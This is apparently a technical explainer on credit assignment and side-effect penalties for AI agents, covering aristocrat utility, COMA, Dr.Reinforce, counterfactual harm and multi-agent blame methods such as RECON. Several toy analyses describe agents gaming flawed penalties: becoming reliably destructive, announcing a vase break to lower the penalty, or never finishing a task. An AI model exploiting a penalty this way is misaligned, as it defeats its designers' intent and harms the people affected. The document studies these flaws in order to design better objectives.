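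An unbiased learning signal and a harmless default are therefore separate requirements, and an agent's habits can provide only the first. For example, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the boundary between benefit and harm at the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. Huang's cars didn't need their default to separate benefit from harm, because their task reward already penalized collisions.

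## What if the default is what the agent was expected to do?

An action drawn from the agent's stored experience is a single guess at what the agent would normally do. The aristocrat utility instead subtracts the average G over all the actions the agent might have taken, so the reward is positive if the chosen action turns out better for the team than the agent's usual behaviour and negative if worse.

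"Expected" is a statistical term here, but in everyday speech it can also mean "required". If a nurse forgets a patient's tablets every evening, everyone predicts that it will happen again, even though the nurse is required to give them. An impact penalty creates very different incentives depending on which meaning defines the default.

### A yardstick that moves with the agent

Wolpert and Tumer describe a self-consistency problem with aristocrat utility. A player calculates this utility from the current probabilities of its own moves. Once it starts pursuing the utility, those probabilities change, so the utility no longer matches them.

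This can mislead a learner. Suppose the corridor robot discovers a third route, through the courtyard, which gives a G of 10. Early on, it takes the corridor 80% of the time and each of the other routes 10%, so its expected G is 8.3. Later, it takes the courtyard 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, so its expected G is 9.7.

| Route | G | Early reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
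| Lift | 9 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Courtyard | 10 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Both reward columns rank the routes correctly, but comparing a reward from one column with a reward from the other can give the wrong ranking. If the robot compares the 0.7 it earned earlier in the lift with the 0.3 it now earns in the courtyard, it may go back to the lift. The next lift trip would earn −0.7 and correct the mistake, but that trip would lose a point of G.

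Wolpert and Tumer say this can be avoided, but they usually find it easier to fix a clamp in advance, as they did in the bar problem, so that the payoff doesn't depend on the player's own probabilities. A program can also recalculate the average from its current policy at every update and use the result only for that update.

The aristocrat utility is easiest to calculate when an agent has few options. Tumer and Wolpert tested it in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* on a set of faulty measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. The task was to choose a subset with an average error as close to zero as possible. One agent per device decided whether to include it, so the average in the aristocrat utility covered only two outcomes.

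With 100 devices, agents using the aristocrat utility did best. Agents that all received G did worse than a simple search that tried new combinations and kept any improvement. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility beat that search by a factor of up to twenty. A larger collection offers more ways to make errors cancel, but only agents with the aristocrat utility took advantage of this. Agents with a wonderful life utility improved at about the same rate as random selection.

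### Averaging the outcomes or the actions

The average clamp is a shortcut that evaluates G at the agent's average action instead of averaging G over its possible actions. Wolpert and Tumer note that the shortcut is exact only if the expected value of G equals G at the expected action, though they expect it to work well when G is fairly smooth.

In the measuring-device example, the average outcome differs from the outcome of the average action. Suppose the other agents have chosen two devices with errors of 3 and −1, which average 1. Agent i's device has an error of −2, so including it brings the average to 0. If agent i includes its device half the time, the average outcome is an error of 0.5. The average action is to include half a device, which gives an error of (3 − 1 − 1) ÷ 2.5 = 0.4.

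The average action may be one that no agent could take, such as including half a device. Wolpert and colleagues used the shortcut in a problem where each agent had to put one item in one of many bins. With 50 bins, the default puts a fiftieth of the item in each. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* likewise allows clamping to produce a series of states that violates the system's dynamical laws.

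The choice of default doesn't affect how a difference reward ranks actions, because the default cancels. In an impact penalty, it can reverse the incentive. Suppose a robot passes a vase on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The vase always survives, so the average outcome is an intact vase, but the average action is to drive straight into it, and a penalty that used this action as the default would penalize the robot for leaving the vase intact.

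The robot gets no penalty for passing safely if the default is the average outcome. If the default is the average action, the vase is already broken in the comparison. An absolute gap then penalizes the robot for leaving the vase intact but not for smashing it, while a truncated gap penalizes neither.

### COMA and Dr.Reinforce

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, brought the aristocrat utility into deep reinforcement learning. It trains a neural network, called a critic, to predict the team's long-run return, Q, from the state and the joint action. Each agent then learns from

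Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₖ πᵢ(k | s) · Q(s, ⟨a₋ᵢ, k⟩)

where k runs over the agent's possible actions, πᵢ(k | s) is the probability that it takes action k in state s, and a₋ᵢ is what the other agents did. The critic can score each alternative without replaying it in the world. During training it sees everything, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

Castellini and colleagues argued in 2020 that Q is hard to learn. The critic learns partly from its own predictions about later steps, which keep changing, and it has to be accurate even for actions that the agents rarely try. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the aristocrat utility to the immediate reward and adds up the results over the episode. When the reward function is unknown, a second version trains a network to predict it. Predicting observed rewards is an ordinary regression problem because the targets don't keep changing.

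They compared the methods on two tasks in a 10 by 10 grid, with ten runs for each setting. In the first, agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. With three agents, COMA and the version with predicted rewards both learned good policies. Both did worse in larger teams, though COMA was always the worse of the two. The version with exact rewards did well throughout.

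In the second task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey within one square. The version with predicted rewards did almost as well as the exact one. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that each learned independently from the shared reward. The comparison was partly a test of how accurately each method's network predicted, since the researchers found larger errors in COMA's critic than in their reward network, especially in the landmark task.

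Castellini and colleagues also give a proof that Dr.Reinforce leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average. The proof seems to work only when the agent's action doesn't affect later states. They treat the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action, but its later terms depend on states that this action helps bring about.

The consequence is easy to see once we average a single difference reward over the agent's own policy:

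E[Dᵢ] = E[G] − E[G] = 0

This holds in every state, good or bad, so the agent's future difference rewards add up to zero on average from any state it reaches. The agent learns which action is best for the next reward but, on average, nothing about what comes later.

In the earlier example, the robot could park in an alcove or in the kitchen doorway, and a fixed default made it prefer the doorway. With Dr.Reinforce, the robot gets the same reward for either place on the first move and an average reward of zero on the second, so it has no preference, even though the alcove is better for the team. COMA avoids this problem by using long-run returns.

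The experiments may not have exposed the flaw because good moves in both tasks often led to reward quickly. A step towards an uncovered landmark raises the team's reward straight away, and a single step can bring the prey into range.

### A penalty for being unpredictable

The aristocrat utility averages zero, which helps when it is used as a learning signal but makes it useless as a penalty for side effects. The following calculation applies it to a vase, and doesn't appear to be in either literature.

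Let the vase be worth 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is broken, and let the agent break it with probability p. The expected value is 1 − p. The agent therefore earns p when it leaves the vase intact and −(1 − p) when it breaks it, which gives an average of

(1 − p) · p − p · (1 − p) = 0

An agent that breaks every vase earns the same average reward as one that breaks none. A learning program can still use this reward, because leaving the vase intact always earns exactly 1 more than breaking it.

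Suppose the designer tries to fix this by penalizing the absolute gap. The agent then pays p whenever the vase survives and 1 − p whenever it breaks:

(1 − p) · p + p · (1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

A truncated gap penalizes only the breakages, so its average is half as large. The last column of the table adds a task reward of 0.2 for breaking the vase and subtracts the absolute penalty with β = 1. The agent perhaps earns this reward because driving through the vase saves time.

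| Chance of breaking the vase | Signed average | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty | Task reward minus absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.20** |

The penalty is highest for an agent that breaks half the vases and zero for one that breaks them all, so it discourages unpredictability rather than harm. Raising the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help, because an agent that breaks every vase has zero penalty at any weight and keeps the extra task reward.

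The self-consistency problem now matters too. An agent that treats its past record as fixed doesn't account for the fact that becoming reliably destructive could lower its penalties. It compares the penalty for breaking the next vase with the penalty for sparing it. With the same numbers and an absolute gap, it spares the vase if it has broken fewer than 40% of them so far and breaks it if it has broken more, so its early behavior determines which habit it ends up with.

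If the designer squares the gap instead, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is the variance of the outcome. Economists often use variance as a measure of risk, but an agent that avoids variance can still do harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example.

Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

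An assistant that also subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the weight of the penalty. The extra $10 doesn't change the market's ups and downs, so the assistant does better by changing the size of the investment or, if the penalty is heavy enough, cancelling it. Cancelling costs Alice $20 on average. Richens and colleagues attribute the mistake to an objective that doesn't distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses that would have happened anyway.

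### Expectations from outside

The vase penalty would work better if somebody other than the agent set the expectation. Let e be the chance of breakage in the default, while the agent still breaks the vase with probability p. With an absolute gap, the average penalty is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

and with a truncated gap it is only the first part, p(1 − e).

| Chance of breakage in the default | Absolute penalty | Truncated penalty |
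|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | p |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5p |
| 1 | 1 − p | 0 |

If the default never breaks the vase (e = 0), the penalty is proportional to p, the probability that the agent breaks it. When e is one half, an absolute penalty is the same whatever the agent does, and when e is above one half, the penalty falls as the agent breaks the vase more often. A truncated penalty never rewards breakage, but it gets weaker as e rises. If e follows the agent's real behaviour, then e = p and the absolute penalty is again 2p(1 − p).

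The source of the expectation also determines what happens to an agent that should have helped but didn't. Suppose a robot in a care home is meant to bring a resident her tablets at eight, but one evening it stays at its charging point instead. Delivering the tablets is worth 1, and the penalty is the truncated gap with β = 1. The probabilities are invented.

| Default | Chance of delivery in the default | Penalty for staying put |
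|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's own record | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The family's prediction | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A policy copied from a careful nurse | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The robot's written duty | 1 | 1 |

With a **reference policy**, such as the nurse's, the designer sets the norm by choosing whom or what to copy. The robot can't lower the standard by neglecting the resident, because its own behaviour doesn't affect the policy. But, as with the driving policy that spilled coffee, the robot gets no penalty for any harm that the nurse routinely does. Using the absolute gap would also penalize the robot by 0.05 for delivering the tablets, because it has done slightly better than the nurse does on average.

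### What people expected

The family's prediction is an example of a second kind of default, **what people expected the agent to do**. Some impact measure researchers think this is the natural comparison when people talk about how someone's behaviour affected them.

In traffic, comparing another driver with a noop means imagining that driver passing out at the wheel. If we do this for every driver, the comparison is full of crashes and traffic jams, so people have an enormous effect on us simply by staying awake. If we instead compare them with drivers who never left home, the roads in the comparison are empty, and every car has an effect because it slows us down. It is also unclear when this second comparison should start, because people's lives don't divide into episodes. If we compare drivers with what we expected them to do, one who drives normally has almost no effect, and one who passes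 out has a large effect.

This approach also accounts for neglect. If the family expects the robot to bring the tablets, doing nothing departs from the default.

Using expected behavior as the default still requires a counterfactual. The designer has to find out what people expected, and someone has to work out what would have happened if everyone had behaved that way. People may not know what they expected. We can be surprised that a friend is late and also feel that, knowing the friend, we should have seen it coming. This is less of a problem if the aim is only to describe what people find impactful than if it is to write a penalty into a program.

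The more serious problem for a penalty is that people learn what to expect from the robot. If the robot misses the tablets for a month, the family stops expecting it to act, and the penalty for staying put falls. The better their predictions, the closer the penalty comes to 2p(1 − p). A robot could also lower the penalty for breaking the vase by announcing in advance that it was going to, because the family would then predict the break accurately, even though the vase would still be broken.

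A designer could avoid this by asking what people think the robot ought to do, because their answers wouldn't have to change with its behaviour. But those answers would be moral judgements about each situation, and an impact penalty was supposed to save the designer from collecting those.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues start from a definition that is common in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action or policy, which the person asking the question supplies. In words, their measure is

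harm = the expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility), given what actually happened

Harm is the amount by which a person's utility falls below what it would have been under the default, or zero if it doesn't fall below. The agent's objective is the person's utility minus this harm multiplied by a weight λ. Benefit is the amount by which utility rises above the default level, or zero if it doesn't, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals the overall expected gain in utility over the default.

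This measure differs from a comparison of averages because it is calculated "given what actually happened". Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%.

| Measure | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
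|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Harm, patient by patient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Truncated gap from the average untreated outcome | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it. Half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The last row, which isn't in the paper, compares each patient with the average untreated patient, as the aristocrat utility would compare an action with an average outcome. A patient who dies is then 0.5 below the default under either treatment, so the difference between the treatments disappears.

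No trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so to compare outcomes patient by patient, the designer needs a causal model of how the treatment works. Richens and colleagues assume for most of the paper that the designer has such a model, and discuss how to calculate an upper limit on the harm without one.

They applied the measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model from earlier trials and a default dose of zero. The dose with the largest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm, and a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while losing only 2% of the benefit.

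In the original model, penalizing variance also led to a lower dose. The researchers then changed the model so that untreated patients varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation. In the changed model, the dose chosen by penalizing variance was less effective and more harmful than the dose with the largest average benefit.

### Who has to help?

All of these results depend on the default, and an appendix to the paper discusses how to choose one. Richens and colleagues say the practitioner has to make this choice, just as a researcher has to choose the comparison group in a trial. They offer no general method, but they show how the wording of a question often implies which default to use.

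The following table gives four of the paper's cases. The patient dies in each one. The paper reports only whether there was harm, and the sizes of the harms come from applying its formula to the two treatments above.

| What happened | Default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, although guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
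| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2, which caused an allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |

The second doctor and the bystander do the same thing, and their patients die in the same way. Only the default differs, because the doctor had a duty to help. In the third case, the question is whether the treatment itself is harmful, so the researchers don't use the guidelines as the default. If they did, the doctor's action would match the default and the harm would be zero.

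Richens and colleagues also use the choice of default to answer a standard objection to the comparative account of harm. Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs, which would make him happier, but she doesn't. If the default were giving him the clubs, she would have harmed him. They make not giving the default, so she has only failed to benefit him. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default becomes handing them over, and the harm of not doing so is 1.

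These judgements seem right, but whoever picks the default has already made them. Richens and colleagues reply that the question itself is ambiguous. They think we can't say whether an action is harmful without saying what we are comparing it with, just as we can't for whether a treatment is effective. That is a reasonable answer for someone looking back at a single case, but a designer has to choose the comparison in advance for every situation the agent might meet.

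The paper's main guarantee doesn't help with choosing a default either. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises their objective never takes an action if another is at least as good for the person on average and less harmful. The proof works for any default because harm is measured relative to that default. If the default were to smash the vase, an agent could smash it and cause no harm by this measure.

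We could avoid choosing a default by calculating the harm against every possible one and keeping the largest figure. The bystander would then have harmed the patient, and Alice would have harmed Bob by keeping her clubs. Richens and colleagues reject this method for their examples. They also discuss a rival definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, which counts an outcome as harmful only if it falls below a default level of wellbeing. Someone still has to choose that level. If it is the same for everybody, a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's money may not count as harming the winner, who is still rich.

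For the care home robot, the designer could make delivering the tablets the default. With a truncated gap, the robot would then be penalized β for staying put and nothing for delivering. Rewarding it with β for each delivery and nothing for staying put would create the same incentive, since the two schemes differ by a constant. A designer who knows the robot's duties well enough to write them into the default could therefore put them in its task reward instead.

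## What happens when other agents react or contribute to the same harm?

A default action specifies what the agent does in the comparison, but the designer also has to decide what everyone else does. Difference rewards usually hold other people's actions fixed, while an inaction baseline usually lets them respond. The two methods give different results when someone changes her plans because of the agent, and both can give wrong results when several agents cause the same harm.

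### A three-minute detour

In an invented example, the delivery robot stops in the corridor. A clerk who would have walked through in one minute sees the robot and takes the stairs, which takes four. If the designer removes the robot but keeps the clerk on the stairs, her walk still takes four minutes, so the measured effect is 0 minutes. If the designer reruns the scene without the robot, she takes the corridor, so the measured effect is 3 minutes.

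Holding her route fixed also distorts the robot's incentives. Suppose G is the negative of the number of minutes she walks, and the robot could have taken the lift and left the corridor clear.

| What the designer subtracts from G | Reward for the corridor | Reward for the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | −1 |
| G without the robot, her route kept | 0 | 0 |
| G without the robot or her walk | −4 | −1 |
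| G without the robot, after a rerun | −3 | 0 |

In the second row, the robot gets the same reward either way, so it has no reason to save her the three minutes. The proof that the default cancels relied on everyone else behaving the same way whichever action the agent takes. Here her route depends on the robot's route, so the subtracted term falls from −1 to −4 along with G.

An impact penalty also fails to count the detour if the designer treats the woman's route as fixed. The stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts misses it as well, because by the time she turns towards the stairs, the robot is already in the corridor whether it acts or does nothing at that step.

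The third row uses Wolpert and Tumer's more drastic clamping, which erases everything the agent affected. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), they prove that this payoff is factored however the system evolves, because nothing in the subtracted term depends on the agent's action. The payoff ranks the corridor and the lift correctly, but it measures impact poorly because the robot loses a point for the minute she would have walked anyway.

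Erasing everything a decision affects is also hard in practice. In Wolpert and Tumer's computer network, each router passes packets on to other routers, so a single decision can affect most of the network. They approximated this by erasing all traffic bound for the same destination during one short period, and ignored how other routers respond to congestion. They will also leave out agents that they know a decision affects if the effect through those agents is small enough to be mostly noise. The payoff is then not quite factored, but the routers can learn from it more easily. The approximation still worked well, and costs per packet were up to 32% higher when each router instead chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets.

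The same paper uses Braess's paradox as an example of reactions turning a harmless change into a harmful one. Six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a cost of 83. Then a link road opens between the routes. When all six look for their own lowest-cost route, each ends up with a cost of 92. The new road would have no measured effect in a comparison that kept the drivers on their old routes, but a rerun that let them choose again would show an increase of 9 per driver.

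### What a rerun has to know

A rerun requires a model of how people respond. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that several causal models can fit the same observations but imply different answers about what would have happened. They have to add assumptions about the source of the randomness for the data to determine a single answer.

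Their definitions cover both ways of measuring the clerk's detour. The total counterfactual effect changes one action and lets everyone respond. The state-specific effect changes the action but keeps all later actions as they were. The difference between them is not the same as the effect of people's reactions alone, measured with the original action left in place, as a fourth case shows. Suppose that if the clerk had walked into the blocked corridor, she would have waited for the robot and taken six minutes.

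| Her route | Robot in the corridor | Robot removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 4 | 4 |
| Corridor | 6 | 1 |

Removing the robot while she stays on the stairs changes nothing. Changing only her route, with the robot still there, adds two minutes. These two effects add up to +2, but the total effect of removing the robot is −3. The formula that does work is

total effect = effect through people's reactions − reverse state-specific effect

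The last term is the difference between the blocked corridor and the clear one when she takes the corridor in both cases, or 6 − 1 = 5. The total is 2 − 5 = −3. Holding her choice fixed at the stairs gives 0 because the robot can only delay someone who uses the corridor.

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the formula to a simulated patient with sepsis, whom a clinician and an AI assistant treat over many steps. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and chosen a different treatment. The researchers attribute 45.6% of this effect to the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. A difference reward that held those later decisions fixed would leave out that 45.6%.

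### Teams that act in turn

Reactions matter even more when agents work in a fixed order. In one test in *COSAC*, a language model writes a plan for a short program, a second writes the code, a third reviews it and a fourth produces the final version. Only the final program gets a score. If we swap the plan for another but keep everything the later models wrote, the score stays the same. The ordinary aristocrat utility, which holds the other agents' actions fixed, would therefore give the planner zero credit for any plan.

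The Sequential Aristocrat Utility treats earlier and later teammates differently. Let p be the moves made before the agent's turn, a its own action, q the moves that followed and R the team's reward. The utility is

U = R(p, a, q) − E[R(p, a′, q′)]

where a′ comes from the agent's own policy and q′ from the later agents' policies, given p and a′. The earlier moves stay as they were, since the agent can't have influenced them. The later moves have to vary with a′, and because the later agents may act at random, the formula averages over what they might do.

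In practice, the agent learns from a version that also averages the first term:

A = E[R | p, a] − E[R | p]

Suppose the robot takes the corridor half the time and the lift half the time. The clerk's average walk is then 2.5 minutes, so the robot earns −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 for the corridor and −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 for the lift. The difference is 3, as it should be.

Any subtracted term that depends only on p would give the same difference, because p is already fixed when the agent chooses. The optimality theorem in *COSAC* picks out one of these terms. Let b(p) be any such term, and let J(b) be the expected square of the agent's utility after averaging over the later agents' moves. Then

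J(b) = J(b*) + E[(b*(p) − b(p))²]

where b*(p) is the expected reward given the earlier moves. Every other choice makes J larger. The proof uses the same property of averages that favoured the average clamp in the bar problem. The theorem shows that b* removes all the variation in reward that earlier moves can explain. It doesn't remove randomness in what later agents do, which is why the learning version averages over that as well.

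Replaying every alternative to calculate these averages would require many extra rewards. Instead, the method fits a model of the team's reward to one batch of attempts, samples what the later agents would have done, and uses the model to score those samples. In its simplest form, the model adds up a separate score for each agent's action. An agent's credit then splits into a direct part, from its own action, and an indirect part, from the changes it causes in later actions.

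The first experiments used artificial teams in which the researchers could calculate the correct credit exactly. Each agent chose among four actions after seeing the earlier choices. With 16 agents, the squared error in the credit was about 30 times smaller than when every agent received the team's reward. The benefit for learning was smaller and depended on team size. With ten agents, regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) was 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward. With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better, with regret of 0.116 compared with 0.125.

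The researchers also showed how much reactions matter by leaving out the indirect part. When later agents had no systematic tendency to follow earlier ones, this simpler version did as well as the full version or slightly better. The full version did better when the strength of this tendency reached 10, and its lead was larger at 20. But the main comparison used strengths of only 0, 1 and 2, so much of the full version's advantage there probably came from less noisy credit rather than from counting reactions.

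Adding up separate scores also misses cases where the value of one agent's action depends on another's. In one game, two agents earn a point if they both choose odd numbers or both choose even numbers, and lose a point otherwise. The model that adds separate scores had a regret of 0.144 in this game, worse than the shared reward's 0.104. Giving the model a term for each pair of actions lowered its regret to 0.084.

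Two tests used small language models:

- Four models answered ten science questions in turn, with a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. Their average reward during training was 0.721, compared with 0.663 for the shared reward.
- The coding team worked on ten Python tasks and averaged 0.948, compared with 0.867. This cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 61%, but one task accounted for 81% of the improvement. Without that task, the cut was 24%.

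The coding result was also statistically borderline (p = 0.051). The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so the gain was mostly in learning speed.

### Two robots in one corridor

Even when no agent reacts to another, comparing one agent at a time can give strange totals. Suppose two robots stop in a corridor and block it, causing 10 units of harm.

| What it takes to block the corridor | Harm with one robot removed | Each robot pays | Total |
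|---|---|---|---|
| Either robot alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both robots together | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If either robot alone would block the corridor, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets a penalty. Likewise, the two agents got no credit for a token because either would have taken it without the other. If blocking the corridor takes both robots, removing either one clears it, so each gets a penalty for the whole harm.

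Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, find both problems in a similar measure. Each agent's blame is the improvement it could have made by switching to its best policy while the others kept theirs. The total blame can exceed the improvement the whole team could have made, and it can be very small when improving the result takes coordination. Shapley values average an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. They make the shares add up (5 for each robot in both cases), but an agent's share can rise when it switches to a policy that is better for the team.

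The total matters if the designer is dividing a repair bill, because charging 20 for a harm of 10 is plainly wrong. If the designer is training the robots, the total is less important than what each robot gains by changing its behaviour.

Suppose each robot earns a point for using the corridor, and the corridor is blocked only when both are in it. The team's score is −8 with both robots there, 1 with one and 0 with none. Each robot is penalized 10 points for a harm it could prevent by leaving, so the incentive is correct. But both may leave at once, and the team then misses a point that one robot could have earned.

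Suppose either robot can block the corridor alone, and the team scores −8 when both are there, −9 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. Each robot loses a point by leaving alone, so both stay. Changing one robot's default can't help, because the other robot still blocks the corridor. A factored reward doesn't guarantee that the robots will find an improvement that requires both to move.

Reactions can change the penalties in the first case. Suppose the second robot stopped in the corridor only because the first had already blocked it. If we rerun the scene without the first robot, the second doesn't stop and the corridor stays clear. If we rerun it without the second, the first still blocks the corridor. The first robot therefore gets a penalty of 10 and the second gets none, so the penalties add up to the harm. If we instead held the other robot's actions fixed in each rerun, neither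 robot would be penalized.

### A share in other people's returns

A designer can also drop the comparison and reward the robot for how well other people do. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) start from a remark by Amodei and colleagues that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes. They object to measures such as attainable utility because these cover only the agent's own future abilities.

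In their simplest setting, the robot acts first and other agents act after it finishes. While it works, it earns α₁ times its task reward r₁. When it reaches a final state s′, it earns

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the future reward someone can expect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that V is correct. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the robot's own reward and other people's expected future reward, respectively. The robot ignores everyone else if α₂ is 0 and its own task if α₁ is 0.

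Nothing in this formula is a baseline, so the robot has a reason to help people as well as to avoid harming them. To reward only the avoidance of harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is a truncated penalty in another form, since

min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0)

and the first term on the right is a constant. The starting state does little damage here unless something else in the room moves, because the other agents don't act until the robot has finished.

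Rewarding the robot at the end creates a different problem. If other people's prospects are negative, the robot can avoid the deduction by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step of the task gives it a negative reward, future rewards count as much as present ones, and at least one policy always finishes.

When everyone acts at the same time, the robot instead earns a share of the others' rewards at every step:

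α₁ · r₁ + Σᵢ αᵢ · (expected reward of agent i)

The formula assumes that the others follow fixed policies, but their actions can still depend on what the robot does. For example, the clerk's policy might be to take the stairs whenever the corridor is blocked. With her caring coefficient at 1, the robot earns −4 for blocking her way and −1 for taking the lift, so it takes her detour into account. However, it ignores anything she might learn to do, such as avoiding that floor altogether.

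This approach requires the designer to know what other people want, or at least how likely they are to want different things. With the formula for agents that act at the same time, the robot might learn to return a tool it no longer needs, because someone else is waiting for it, but only if the designer has told it that others may want the tool.

### Dividing the penalty among robots

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) tested a difference reward and the considerate reward on side effects that several robots cause together. In one example, a warehouse robot can safely carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor, but several robots doing so at once block people's way.

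Their own method, RECON, begins with each robot planning its task alone. A central program then calculates R_N, the joint penalty for the side effects, and divides it among the robots. Finally, each robot plans again, putting its task first and using its share of the penalty to choose among plans that are good enough for the task.

To set the shares, RECON compares the current state s with the lowest penalty that the robot could have brought about while the others stayed as they were:

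bᵢ(s) = ½ · (R* + ε + R_N(s) − lowest penalty robot i could reach)

Bᵢ(s) = R_N(s) · bᵢ(s) ÷ (sum of b over all robots)

R* is a constant that sets the scale, ε is a small positive number, and Bᵢ is robot i's penalty. Here the default is the best the robot could have done, rather than its absence or a noop. The robot can't do better than this default, so it makes no difference whether the gap is signed, absolute or truncated, as with the nine-room default in the bystander example.

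The second formula makes the shares add up to the joint penalty. For an example that isn't in the paper, suppose three robots are in a corridor and any two large shelves block it. Let the harm and R* both be 10, and ignore ε.

| Large shelves in the corridor | Harm | Charges by removing one robot | RECON's charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |
| Two | 10 | 0, 10, 10 | 2, 4, 4 |
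| One | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With three large shelves, no robot can clear the corridor alone, so removing one robot at a time produces no charges. Under RECON, a robot lowers its charge from 3.3 to 2 by switching to a small shelf, although the corridor is still blocked. One of the others can then clear the corridor and lower its own charge from 4 to 0. RECON therefore gives the robots an incentive to clear the corridor, but the robot with the small shelf still has a charge of 2, even though it could do nothing more to help.

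The penalty in the experiments grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor added little to the harm of ten. This also means that penalizing each robot by the harm its removal would prevent accounts for too little of the total. If the penalty is ln(N + 1) for N robots, eleven robots cause a harm of 2.48, but removing any one of them reduces it by only 0.09. The eleven individual penalties add up to 0.96, less than half the harm.

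### The simulations and the robot trial

Rustagi and Saisubramanian used three simulated settings, each with five layouts. In the first, underwater robots collected chemical samples, and harm occurred when several carried samples close to coral. In the second, robots made soup in a kitchen and had to keep food away from smelly rubbish bins. The third was the warehouse.

RECON was compared with the considerate reward and a modified difference reward. The modified difference reward keeps the robot present and subtracts the highest penalty the robot could have caused, whereas RECON subtracts the lowest.

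This change wouldn't matter if the comparison covered everything the robot could do, because each reference point would be a constant that cancels. But RECON's comparisons change only features relevant to the side effect, such as the size of a shelf, and leave the robot where it is. If the modified difference reward does the same, the reference point varies with the robot's location.

Suppose a robot with a large shelf causes a penalty of 10 in the corridor and none on the open floor, but with a smaller shelf it would cause none in either place. If the penalty is measured from the lowest value for each place, it is 10 in the corridor and 0 on the open floor, so the robot has a reason to go around. If it is measured from the highest, it is 10 − 10 = 0 in the corridor and still 0 on the open floor, so the robot has no reason to prefer either route. This may explain part of the modified difference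 reward's poor performance, though the paper doesn't test it separately.

In the simulations, RECON had lower penalties than both alternatives in all three settings and across different team sizes, with half the robots changing their plans, but it was slower. With 100 robots, the underwater task took 4.0 minutes to solve with RECON, compared with 2.9 for the difference reward and 1.1 for the considerate reward. The kitchen task took 205, 174 and 121 minutes, respectively.

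Rustagi and Saisubramanian then ran the underwater task with two wheeled robots on a floor map whose layout made some side effects unavoidable. They measured the percentage of states in which a side effect occurred.

| Method | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.3% |
| Modified difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| RECON with generalisation | 10.3% |

The modified difference reward did about as well as using no penalty, since the gap of 1.5 points is much smaller than the standard deviations of 5 to 7. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think the considerate reward did worse because the joint penalty is small when there are few robots, so each robot takes less care.

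RECON's advantage is large, but the trial can't show what caused it. The version tested differed from the modified difference reward in its reference point, in how it divided the penalty, and in its use of a learned model to extend the penalties to states the robots hadn't encountered. A removal-based difference reward with the same learned model would have been a more informative comparison.

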